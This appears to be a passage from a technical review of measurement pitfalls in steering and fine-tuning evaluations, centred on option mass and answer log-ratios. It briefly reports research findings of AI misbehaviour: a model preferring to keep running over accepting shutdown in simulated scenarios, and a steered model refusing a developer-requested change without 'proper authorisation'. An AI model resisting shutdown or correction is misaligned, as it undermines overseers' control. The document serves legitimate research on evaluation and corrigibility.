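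Balancing a test set so that A and B are the target answer equally often removes letter bias from the average slope, but not from individual questions. Suppose a vector's effect on the log-ratio has a part d that favours the behaviour and a part s that favours the letter A. The slope is d + s when A is the target answer and d − s when B is. If the two slopes are 1.5 and −0.5, d is 0.5 and s is 1. A balanced test set gives an average of 0.5, which is the right value for the behaviour, but steering still moves the log-ratio the wrong way on every question where B is the target. Tan and colleagues found that letter and Yes/No biases explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, though a good deal remained unexplained. Reporting the two slopes separately reveals the bias and needs no new data.

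Researchers can also steer answer position directly. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studies models that write multiple-choice questions and builds a vector from the difference between average activations for two predicted answer positions. If position has its own usable direction, a vector for some other behaviour can accidentally include part of it.

Acquiescence bias is survey researchers' term for the habit of agreeing with whatever a question asserts. In a steered model, a general push towards "yes" would raise the share of "yes" on every question, even if M did not change. Testing for this bias requires questions with an unambiguous "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) warns against phrasings such as "don't you agree", because it isn't always clear whether "yes" then means agreement.

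Experiments on introspection have to rule out this bias. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey steered Claude Opus 4.1 with vectors for individual concepts and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. If steering made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, it would appear to notice even when it hadn't. Lindsey therefore applied the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

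Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this control with Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked 20 questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and ran 750 steered trials per question on each model. Among the questions that each model answered "no" without steering, steering noticeably raised the rate of "yes" answers on only one per model. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time, and Llama said 11.2% of the time that snakes have eyelids.

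But the bias was larger when the questions resembled the main experiment. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half of the trials a researcher would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. At one setting, it said yes in 29% of coherent replies. In the same framing, it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the steered models reported an injected thought in a different model about as often as in themselves. Lederman and Mahowald would have missed most of the bias if they had used only the plain questions. They still found settings where the main effect exceeded all of these controls.

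Their percentages share q's limitation because they exclude incoherent replies. The researchers kept a steering strength if at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer and detection reached 25% at the best layer. A high rate of "yes" can therefore come from a small minority of the model's replies.

### Answers in words the scorer does not count

Even without steering, a model can give a valid answer that the scorer misses. When Lederman and Mahowald gave Llama the prompt "Name a fruit.", it assigned 86% probability to "P" as the first token, probably the start of a longer fruit name, and 1.6% to "apple". With the prompt "A fruit:", it assigned 88.5% to "apple". A scorer that counted only whole fruit names could therefore give the first prompt a very low option mass.

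*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea that different wordings of an answer compete for probability. In the paper's example, the question is what a person who wants to be submerged in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. This leaves little for the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" can get more. M is then low, and q is biased against answers that have common synonyms.

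Holtzman and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic opening such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one commonsense test from 61.0% to 66.7% but lowered it on another from 57.6% to 53.5%. The adjusted scores are ratios whose sum can exceed one, so they can't be used to detect a low M.

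Single letters have few synonyms, so this problem mainly affects tests whose answers are words. Steering can make it worse. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments, one of the tokens that a sycophancy vector favoured was "absolutely", which can mean yes. In an invented example, a model starts with 0.60 on "Yes", 0.35 on "No" and 0.05 on other tokens. Steering changes this to 0.20 on "Yes", 0.60 on "Absolutely", 0.15 on "No" and 0.05 on the rest. If the scorer ignores "Absolutely", M falls from 0.95 to 0.35 and the share of "Yes" falls from 0.63 to 0.57, so steering seems to have made the model less agreeable. Counting "Absolutely" as a yes puts M back at 0.95 and raises the share to 0.84, so M fell only because the list of permitted answers left that word out. Adding up the probabilities of different spellings of "Yes" would not fix this, because "Absolutely" is a different word.

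*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when missing synonyms can't change the result. If the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the top option would win even if every missing token were a synonym of the runner-up. With two permitted answers, this condition holds when the leading answer's raw probability is above one half. In the example, "Yes" meets the condition before steering, at 0.60, but not after, at 0.20.

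They also found that listing the options in the prompt substantially raised option mass across three datasets, but accuracy dropped for some models, including the 30-billion-parameter OPT. A prompt that restores option mass may also change which option the model gives the highest probability, so researchers need to measure the effect of steering again under the new prompt.

### Incoherent output

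Strong steering can damage a model's output in general. Lindsey's steered model gave replies that were neither "yes" nor "no" at high strengths, though not at the strength used in the main experiments. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the share of valid responses stayed above 88% for every question category up to a strength of 2, then fell below 68% for every category at 4. The paper argues from this that its main results, at strengths up to 2, reflect real shifts in agreement. That argument is reasonable for large shifts, but invalid responses could account for a shift of a few percentage points.

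Option mass (M) alone can't identify incoherence. It can be low when replies are fluent but don't choose an answer, as in IBM's sycophancy example. M also covers only one token, so an answer prefill may keep it high even if everything after the letter is nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald's grading separates garbled replies from off-topic ones, which helps show whether steering has damaged the model's writing or only changed its topic.

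A more specific sign in the answer scores is that q stops depending on the question, as the theory of steering strength predicts for very large vectors. If q hardly varies between questions at a given strength, its average reflects which of the two tokens the vector makes more likely, even where M is high.

### Refusals and clarifying questions

A vector that makes a model decline to choose between A and B lowers M, so it causes off-format drift as defined here. Whether this is an error depends on what the vector is for. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to models on prompts they would otherwise answer. The experiment was designed to increase refusals, and they generally did increase, most in Llama models and least in Gemma models.

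*Steering to Say No* (2026) steers models that take both images and text so that they refuse questions outside a chosen subject. It scores the first token by the log-odds of refusal words such as "Sorry" and "I" against all other tokens:

log[P(refusal words) / (1 − P(refusal words))]

The refusal score uses the same formula as the log-odds of option mass, but with a different set of tokens. In a multiple-choice version of the test, a fall in option mass (M) would count as success on questions outside the subject and as failure on questions within it. The refusal score can also mislead, because "I" can begin an answer such as "I think the answer is B" as well as a refusal.

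Refusing to choose is also different from choosing an option that describes a refusal. Gao and colleagues tested the published CAA refusal vectors on two Llama 2 models. The log-ratio in favour of the refusing option rose by 2.8 in the smaller model and 3.8 in the larger one, but the models' open-ended replies showed no clear increase in refusal. Swapping A and B left the multiple-choice effect almost unchanged, so letter-following does not explain the gap.

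Part of the explanation may be that a multiple-choice format discourages refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open and multiple-choice versions of questions about hazardous knowledge. Two small models often refused the open versions but almost always chose a letter when given options, even on questions they usually refused when open. A high M under a letter-only instruction is therefore weak evidence that the model would answer the same question in conversation. The researchers counted a multiple-choice reply as a refusal whenever the unrestricted top token was not one of the letters. This works as a rough measure when such tokens are rare, but in a steered model it would also count reasoning, synonyms and gibberish as refusals.

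Other interventions are meant to make the model leave the format without refusing. *AmbiSteer* (2026) steers models to ask for clarification or list several answers when a question about an image is ambiguous. For these vectors, the result to report is the probability of the intended kind of reply. M alone can't distinguish that kind of reply from any other departure from the format.

A vector can also take the model out of the format for reasons unrelated to the intended concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that if the two sets of prompts used to build a vector differ in answer format, the vector may encode that difference along with the concept. Suppose a researcher builds an honesty vector from honest replies in full sentences and dishonest replies in single letters. Adding it would probably lower M even if honesty had nothing to do with format. Rebuilding the vector from honest and dishonest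 replies in the same format would show how much of the drop in M remains.

### "Neither" and "unknown"

If two options are both false, "Neither" may be the best reply. If "Neither" isn't a permitted answer, moving probability to it lowers M and counts as drift, even though the model has become more accurate. The same change would not affect M if "Neither" were permitted, so any figure for option mass has to be reported with the list of permitted answers.

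Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied the second case. They used BBQ, a test for stereotypes in which one of the three options says that the answer is unknown. For questions where "unknown" is correct, BBQ's bias score equals

answer rate × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

The answer rate is the fraction of replies that name a group, and the stereotyped share is calculated from those replies alone. The score has the same form as M × (q(A) − q(B)), with counts of replies in place of probabilities. Steering that makes the model choose "unknown" more often moves the score towards zero even if the stereotyped share stays the same.

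Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B by removing the part of its activations that lay along a stereotype direction. The bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions fell in all eleven categories. On questions where the context determines the answer, BBQ excludes "unknown" replies from the score, which fell in only eight categories. For religion, the score on these questions rose from 0.017 to 0.075, while the answer rate on the ambiguous questions fell from 0.845 to 0.485. In a separate check of 1,500 questions with a determinable answer, the model wrongly switched to "unknown" on 20.8%.

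The pattern was different in Llama 3.2 3B, where the answer rate barely moved but the score on determinable questions fell in all six categories tested. Because "unknown" is a permitted answer, M calculated over all three options could have stayed near 1 in both models. To detect such changes, researchers need to report the probability of "unknown" separately or calculate a second option mass over the two groups alone.

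### Reasoning and answers in sentences

If steering makes a model begin its reply with "Based on" or "Let's consider", M falls at the first token and the case counts as drift at that position, even though the model may still name an answer later. The first-token q is also a poor guide to the eventual choice, because it describes a reply that would have begun differently. Both points also apply when the model gives a correct answer in a sentence, such as "The best option is B."

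First-token scores can differ from a model's text answers even without steering. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these scores badly misrepresented the text answers of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, and warned especially about sensitive questions where refusal is likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two measures on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemma 7B scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text answer, while Mistral 7B's scores were almost the same, at 53.2% and 53.6%.

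A low M in a steered model is therefore evidence of drift only if M was higher without steering. If a model already answers in sentences, its M is low before steering, so steering could turn its answers into refusals with almost no change in M. To tell these cases apart, researchers can let the model finish its reply and judge the text, or use an answer prefill.

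## What has been measured in steered and fine-tuned models

Very few studies of activation steering have published option mass both with and without the intervention. The utility curves from Xu and colleagues come closest to a plot of option mass against steering strength. Other researchers have filtered their results by option mass without reporting it, or have measured a related quantity. The most detailed figures come from fine-tuning. They show how far option mass can fall when a training objective depends only on the ratio between the answers' probabilities, but not how often steering vectors have the same effect.

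### Weak steering

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* makes option mass a condition for steering. Farhad Davaripour gave the model simulated scenarios in which it chooses between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The steering direction is the gradient of the KEEP logit minus the STOP logit, averaged over 24 training scenarios. When a classifier detects a shutdown scenario and the model prefers KEEP, the procedure steers away from KEEP at the last prompt position in layer 10. It tries strengths of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of the activation's length.

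The procedure uses the first strength that changes the answer to STOP, lowers the probability of KEEP and leaves enough total probability, M, on the two letters. M must be at least 0.5 and no more than 0.02 below its unsteered value. The second limit is much stricter, since the 0.5 floor matters only if M was below 0.52 before steering. If no strength qualifies, the procedure keeps the original answer.

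Davaripour presented every scenario with its options in both orders and counted each order separately. Among the correctly detected shutdown cases in which the model preferred KEEP, the procedure changed 2 of 39 answers in the validation set and 2 of 84 in the held-out set. All four cases involved shutting down the model itself, and in all four the model already chose STOP when the options came in the other order, so its original preference for KEEP was probably slight.

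The choice of rule suggests that the count was low more because candidates never switched to STOP than because steering pushed probability off the letters and made them fail the mass check. Davaripour compared 160 rules on the training scenarios, including versions that allowed M to fall by 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10, and a rule with the strictest limit scored best. If many switches had lowered M by between 0.02 and 0.10, a looser limit would have allowed more of them and should have scored better, unless it also changed answers on the control tasks. The paper doesn't separate the two groups of rejected candidates, but the saved records are public, so it may be possible to count them directly.

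Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tested whether questions that leave the format distort the log-ratio. They asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to judge whether their own answers to test questions were correct. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers on prompts asking for Yes or No. They added it three quarters of the way through the network at seven strengths from −1 to 1, where one unit is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction.

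They then calculated the slope of the log-ratio against strength twice, once on all questions and once on only those the model answered in the requested format at every strength. The figures are averages over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

| Answer format | Slope, all questions | Slope, questions always in format | Rise in "correct" verdicts from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes means correct | 2.39 | 2.39 | 9.3 points |
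| A means correct | 1.30 | 1.31 | 4.3 points |
| B means correct | 0.46 | 0.48 | 2.7 points |

The format check changes the slopes by about 4% at most. Random vectors of matching size gave slopes of 0.0003 or less, so the steering effect is real. This is good evidence that off-format questions can have little effect on the log-ratio when steering is weak.

The agreement between the two slopes is weaker evidence that M stayed high. They would agree if few questions left the format, or if many did and their log-ratios moved at the same rate as the rest. Jang and colleagues don't report how many questions they dropped. The first explanation seems more likely, because a push of one standard deviation keeps the activations within the model's usual range along that direction.

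The last column shows that a log-ratio can change much more than behaviour does, even without drift. Between strengths of −1 and 1, the Yes/No log-ratio moved by about 4.8, enough to multiply the odds of a "correct" verdict by about 120, yet the share of such verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points. The slope is the same on questions that stayed in format, so drift probably doesn't explain the gap. On most questions, one verdict was probably so much more likely than the other that a shift of this size didn't reverse it.

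The format check also does not correct for a push towards one letter. Among questions that stayed in format, the slope was 1.31 when A meant "correct" and 0.48 when B did, which is what a push of about 0.42 towards A would produce. When the vector was applied nearer the output, at nine tenths of the network's depth, the slope when B meant "correct" was −0.16, so steering towards "correct" made the model more likely to give the letter that meant "incorrect".

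### Both answers losing probability

A log-ratio rises by the same amount whether steering makes the target answer more likely or the other answer less likely. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring the two likelihoods separately. For each of three behaviours, they took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write two continuations of each prompt, one that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. They then measured how likely Llama 2 7B Chat was to produce each continuation, with and without steering. The CAA vectors came from the original CAA study and were applied at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2.

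The main score covers the quarter of samples on which the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for the behaviour. Inference-time intervention, a method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, raised the score for truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered the score for untruthful ones by 0.08. The myopia vector, meant to make the model prefer immediate rewards, lowered both scores, by 0.02 for myopic continuations and 0.05 for farsighted ones. Because the gap between them still widened by 0.03, the vector would have looked modestly successful on a score based on the difference. The corrigibility vector had a similar but less regular effect, lowering the two scores by 0.01 and 0.04.

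Drift produces this pattern, but the results don't measure drift. Pres and colleagues rescaled the steered and unsteered likelihoods separately, each by a constant taken from that model's own scores, so the changes can't be converted into lost probability. The two continuations are also whole passages, whose combined probability would be tiny in any model. Pres and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method doesn't cover the entire next-token distribution.

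They do give the distribution for one reply, to a prompt that offers a new car now or a better model in a year. The myopia vector raised the probability of words for the immediate option, even though the steered reply says that it would prefer "the latter option". At the word that names the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16. Without steering, "immediate", "shorter" and "short" were not among the ten most probable words.

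A scorer that permitted only "latter" and "former" at that point would have favoured the farsighted answer by 78 to 1, because "former" had a probability of 0.005 under steering. Yet words for the myopic choice held more than half of the probability. The option mass would not have revealed the problem either, since it was about 0.31 before steering and 0.40 after. It was low before steering because "option" and "wait" held much of the probability in the unsteered model. Only a list of the words that gained probability shows that the vector was working.

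Pres and colleagues told a model steered with the corrigibility vector that its developers wanted to make its tone more formal, and asked whether it authorised the change. The model picked (A), agreeing to the change, when given two lettered choices, but without them it replied that it was "just an AI" and couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. This difference between formats resembles the one that Gao and colleagues found with the CAA refusal vectors, though one prompt can't establish how common it is.

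The side effects of steering may also depend on whether the model is fine-tuned. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) found that steering against social bias suppressed stereotypical outputs as intended in pretrained models, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not show this difference. The researchers hypothesise that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that a vector for one behaviour also affects others.

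This result's relevance to drift depends on which answers count as permitted. If the unrelated outputs are outside the permitted set, suppressing them raises the option mass M, and the raw probabilities of both answers can rise without changing their ratio. A researcher who looked only for a fall in M would miss this side effect.

### Stronger steering

Measuring the change in the whole next-token distribution can bound drift even without a record of M. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, steered at layer 21 with a difference of average activations. It also reports this divergence for random vectors of matching size.

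| Strength | KL, steering vector | KL, random vector | Largest possible change in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 | 0.39 |

The last column is not in the paper and is calculated using Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the probability of any set of tokens to √(KL/2). If the divergences are averages in natural-log units, the column gives an upper bound on the average change in M for the steering vector, whatever the permitted answers are. The true change could be much smaller.

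When the strength doubles, the divergence roughly quadruples, but the limit on the change in M only doubles. At a strength of 20, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on MMLU and from 75.4% to 75.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Neither drop was statistically significant, yet M could have changed by as much as 0.19 on the steered prompts. Even a KL limit of 0.1, which earlier work on refusal used, allows M to change by up to 0.22.

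The random vectors produced more than half as much divergence as the real one at every strength, so much of the divergence may come from the size of the added vector rather than its direction. Steering against the behaviour also made replies less decisive, with 41% non-decisive compared with 27% in the comparison case.

Stronger steering can increase the log-ratio while making the text worse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) steered models on ten sets of two-option questions about traits such as corrigibility and myopia. Ordinary strengths did not work on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, but often made the replies incoherent or off topic. Their method samples five candidate strengths for each prompt and tests how much each one changes the logit difference. The strengths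 it selects are mostly between about 3 and 4.

This fits the theory of drift, but Becker and colleagues don't report option mass and give no figure for the damage at a strength of 8. Their published coherence ratings cover average strengths from 3.0 to 4.2 and show no trend, staying between 3.67 and 3.87 out of 5. The text seems to begin breaking down somewhere above that range.

Becker and colleagues also track entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, and they treat high entropy as a sign of too much steering. But low entropy doesn't rule out drift. A model that always begins its reply with "I" has zero entropy at that token and, on a test that permits only A and B, zero option mass.

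Steering apparently often damages a model's general ability. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review by researchers who have run several steering studies, describes the loss of performance as often highly significant. Nobody has established how much of that damage is lost option mass on multiple-choice tests.

### Fine-tuning on the ratio alone

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports the largest measured falls in option mass. It tests whether training a model towards one side of a value disagreement makes it worse at taking the other side on request. The questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The answers fall along six cultural dimensions, including individualism against collectivism. The researchers trained one copy of the model towards each side of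 each dimension, for a total of twelve runs per setting.

The evaluation labelled the two options A and B and compared the probabilities of the letters at the first token, averaged over both orders. Before training, Llama 3.1 gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.91 to 0.95. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce replies that a learned reward model scores highly, their combined probability was below 0.40 in most settings.

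The training objective helps to explain this. During training, Dierking and colleagues scored the full sentences describing the options instead of the letters. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises −log P(target), which equals −log q − log M, where M is now the total probability of the two sentences and q is the target's share of it. The −log M term penalises any loss of probability from the pair. For Llama, the researchers first divided each sentence's probability by the total for both, so their supervised loss was −log q alone.

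Their RLHF objective has the same property:

J = Σ q(c)·r(c) − (1/β)·KL(q ‖ q_base)

Here r(c) is the reward for option c, q_base is the share before training, and β sets the training pressure, with a larger β weakening the pull towards the original model. Restricting the objective to two options let the researchers calculate both terms exactly instead of estimating them from sampled replies. But both terms depend only on q, so halving the probability of both sentences leaves J unchanged.

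In ordinary RLHF, the KL term covers every possible reply and would resist such a fall. The full divergence splits into three parts:

KL_full = KL(M ‖ M_base) + M·KL(q ‖ q_base) + (1 − M)·KL(others ‖ others_base)

The restricted objective omits the first and third parts. The first compares how the two models divide probability between the permitted answers and all other replies, and the third compares how they divide it among those other replies. If M fell from 0.9 to 0.1 with q unchanged, the restricted divergence would be zero, although the full divergence would be at least 1.76.

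This explains why nothing stopped M from falling, but not what made it fall. An objective that does not depend on M could have left it unchanged. But each update that widens the gap between two sentences also changes weights that affect every other reply, much as in the DPO experiments by Razin and colleagues, and here the objective has no term to correct these side effects.

Dierking and colleagues link the loss of probability on the letters to training with full sentences. This plausibly explains part of the loss, since a model trained on sentences may be less likely to begin with a letter. It can't explain all of the loss, because the sentences lost probability too. After supervised training, the two sentences had almost no probability in three of the twelve runs. After RLHF, their combined probability averaged between 0.19 and 0.58, depending on the training pressure.

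The paper also introduces a training method that works on whole sampled replies and penalizes malformed text and departures from the original model. In its two runs, the probability on the letters fell from 0.97 to 0.82 and from 0.89 to 0.57. These falls are smaller than in most of the RLHF runs, which would be expected if the restricted objective partly caused the drift. But the runs started from a different Llama model and used open-ended prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with ordinary cross-entropy, which would have been another useful comparison, but they report the probability on the letters only for Llama models.

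### Runs that stayed in format

The RLHF results show how much low option mass can affect a conclusion. In this table, "favours trained side" is the share of held-out questions on which the model prefers the answer it was trained towards, without being told to. It starts at 50% on average because the two runs for each dimension train towards opposite answers. Every figure is an average over the final models.

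| β | Letter mass | Sentence mass | Valid open-ended replies | Favours trained side, all 12 runs | Favours trained side, runs with letter mass of at least 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 93% | 51.5% | 44.7% (4 runs) |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 69% | 56.7% | 1.3% (1 run) |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 82% | 68.5% | 97.9% (2 runs) |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 86% | 90.1% | 97.4% (6 runs) |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 91% | 91.2% | 99.5% (4 runs) |
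| 200 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 87% | 95.9% | 98.6% (3 runs) |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 66% | 86.0% | 98.7% (6 runs) |
| 1000 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 67% | 91.7% | 99.4% (6 runs) |

Format collapse, defined as an option mass (the total probability on the option letters) below 0.5, occurred in 64 of the 96 runs.

The row for β = 10 is the clearest published example of drift that the score does not show. The model's preference moved less than 7 percentage points from an even split, which suggests that training did very little, but the letters' total probability fell from above 0.9 to 0.13, the largest drop at any setting tested. The drop did not grow steadily with stronger training pressure.

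The main finding holds at higher pressures. At β = 50 and above, the runs that stayed in format favoured the trained side on 97% to 99% of questions, compared with 86% to 96% for all runs. Including the runs with low option mass made the effect look weaker at these pressures. However, the two columns average over different runs, so part of the gap may reflect which dimensions and sides passed the filter. At β = 10 only one run passes the filter, and it provides almost no evidence about the other eleven.

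Letter mass was also a poor guide to whether the models could still write a sensible answer. Between β = 100 and β = 500, average letter mass rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.41, while the share of open-ended replies that were valid fell from 91% to 66%.

Dierking and colleagues ran a similar check on supervised training. They measured what they call steerability, the model's ability to take either side of a question when the prompt instructs it to, which does not involve activation vectors. Supervised training reduced steerability from 88% of questions to 0.9%. It was also no higher than 0.9% in the six runs that kept at least 0.80 of the probability on the answer letters, so drift did not cause the drop.

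Even so, the multiple-choice test exaggerated the loss. When the researchers removed the options and asked the same models to argue for the side they had been trained against, the replies still leaned toward that side, averaging 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support.

A second round of training, which taught the models to recognise which answer matched a given perspective, restored steerability to 95%. The loss again depended only on the ratio. Afterwards, seven of the twelve models had less than 0.20 of the probability on the letters, and the other five had at least half. This gap fits the tendency of option mass to change fastest near the middle of its range, though twelve models are too few to be sure. Steerability also averaged 95% in the five models that stayed in format, so the recovery does not depend on the seven that drifted. Three of those seven had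 kept at least 0.80 on the letters after the first round, and their multiple-choice scores would not have revealed the later drop.

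## Whether a ratio between unlikely answers still means anything

Some researchers would discard an answer log-ratio when both answers are unlikely. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers language models pick from a range, calls the probability of a valid answer "the precondition for every other measurement" and applies a threshold of 0.10 to that probability in part of its analysis.

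Algebra guarantees that the log-ratio between two answers doesn't depend on the probability of other tokens. People who defend the log-ratio usually also claim that it reflects how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, and that this relative preference is what the experiment is meant to measure. Both of those claims need evidence. Defenders also tend to assume that the ratio would stay the same if the model were made to answer.

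### Why interpretability researchers prefer logit differences

Much of the case for the log-ratio comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another to find the components that produce a behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares ways of measuring the effect. One of its tasks uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". A component that raises the logits of all names makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't help the model choose Mary over John. Its effect cancels in the difference between the two logits, but not in the probability of "Mary". Off-format drift cancels in the same way when a vector lowers the log-probabilities of both answers equally.

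Zhang and Nanda also show that the logit difference can be informative when the answer is very unlikely. When they replaced the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the name that was originally right had an average probability of only 0.0005. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that are known to work against the right name. Measuring by probability detected neither head, because a probability of 0.0005 can hardly fall further, but the logit difference detected both.

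*Forbidden Facts* (2023) defends log scales by arguing that someone should bet very differently on an event with a probability of 0.00001% than on one with a probability of 1%, although the two are less than one percentage point apart. This is right for a bettor who is offered long odds, but the difference matters much less to someone who wants to know what a steered chatbot will usually say.

The log-ratio is also convenient for tracing effects through a network because each component adds a roughly fixed amount to it (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The same component might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Counting changed answers can miss large effects. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the average logit difference on the names task was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. An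 intervention that reduced the difference to 1 would remove most of the preference without changing the model's answer.

When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they also describe how it can mislead. In a typical patching experiment, the model starts by giving the wrong answer a high probability. Any patch that damages the model indiscriminately makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's log-probability and raises the logit difference. Of the five kinds of measure they compare, they give only the logit difference a definite "yes" for producing false positives when a patch breaks the model. They advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

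Steering can raise the log-ratio for a target answer without favouring that answer. Suppose the log-ratio starts at −4 and a strong vector halves every difference between logits. The log-ratio rises to −2. On a question that starts at +4, the same damage lowers it to +2. The two effects cancel on a balanced test set, but not on one where the unsteered model mostly avoids the behaviour, as a safety-trained model usually does with harmful traits. Such damage can bring a negative log-ratio up to zero but not past it, so a clearly positive average after a negative start needs another explanation.

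An evaluation can report both kinds of measure. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities, partly to separate changes in the answers from changes across the whole vocabulary. Both come from the same pass through the model, so adding the second takes almost no extra compute.

### When two letters can stand for two answers

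*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* makes precise the claim that the ratio reflects support. It groups all replies that give the same answer into a "basin", whose mass is their total probability. If each answer has its own single-token label, and the reply begins with one of those labels, the difference between two labels' logits equals the log of the ratio of their basins' masses. This holds because every reply that begins with A counts as answer A, so the probabilities of those replies, however long, add up to p(A), and likewise for B.

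The result is conditional on a valid reply, and low option mass means that valid replies are rare. If s_A is the chance that a reply with any other opening still goes on to choose A, the total probability of A across all replies is

P(chooses A) = p(A) + (1 − M)·s_A

Suppose that A has a first-token probability of 0.04 and B has 0.01, and that replies beginning with any other token choose A 20% of the time and B 60% of the time. A's share of the probability on the two letters is 0.80. Across all replies, the model chooses A with probability 0.23 and B with probability 0.58, so A's share of the choices is 0.28. If the two letters had a combined probability (the option mass, M) of 0.98 instead of 0.05, and A's share of it were still 0.80, A's share of all choices would be 0.79. As M approaches zero, the ratio between complete answers approaches s_A/s_B, the ratio of A to B among replies that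 begin with another token, and the letters' ratio no longer affects it.

A scorer can also count an ordinary word as an option label. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct began some replies with the article "A", as in "A clever question!". This hardly affects the score when option mass is high, but when it is low, the article could account for most of p(A) and raise the log-ratio without any support for option A.

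The order of the options matters too. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* models each label's logit as the log of its answer's mass, plus an effect of its position, plus a term common to all the options in that presentation. Averaging the logits over balanced orders then recovers the right ratio. Drift that changes only the common term doesn't affect this ratio. But if drift also changes each answer's average logit by up to ε, the log-ratio can be wrong by up to 2ε, and the ranking of two answers is safe only when their log-ratio is larger than that. The paper doesn't estimate ε for trained models, so the bound can't be used to tell whether a given steered model's rankings are safe.

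Averaging shares instead of logits causes a further error even if the model of position effects is exactly right. If the true log-ratio is 1 and position adds or subtracts 3, the shares in the two orders are 0.98 and 0.12. Their average is 0.55, while the correct share is 0.73. The average still identifies the preferred answer but makes the preference look much weaker.

### Scores that worked and failed at almost no option mass

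Guo and colleagues provide the best test of whether scores are useful when they come from answers the model is very unlikely to give. They used unsteered models, whose option mass was low because of the prompt.

In the forecasting task, a model writes a note of at most 32 words about a passage. The same model then acts as a reader and answers a multiple-choice question about the passage from the note alone. Finally, given the note and the question, it forecasts how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The scored forecast is the average of these five numbers, weighted by the model's renormalised probabilities for them and divided by 100.

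The quoted question ends with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models tended to follow that instruction first. Qwen3 4B's most probable first token was an answer letter on 118 of the 120 prompts in one set. The median option mass on the five forecast numbers was 1.42 × 10⁻¹⁵. Deleting the quoted instruction removed the answer-letter openings in all three Qwen3 models tested.

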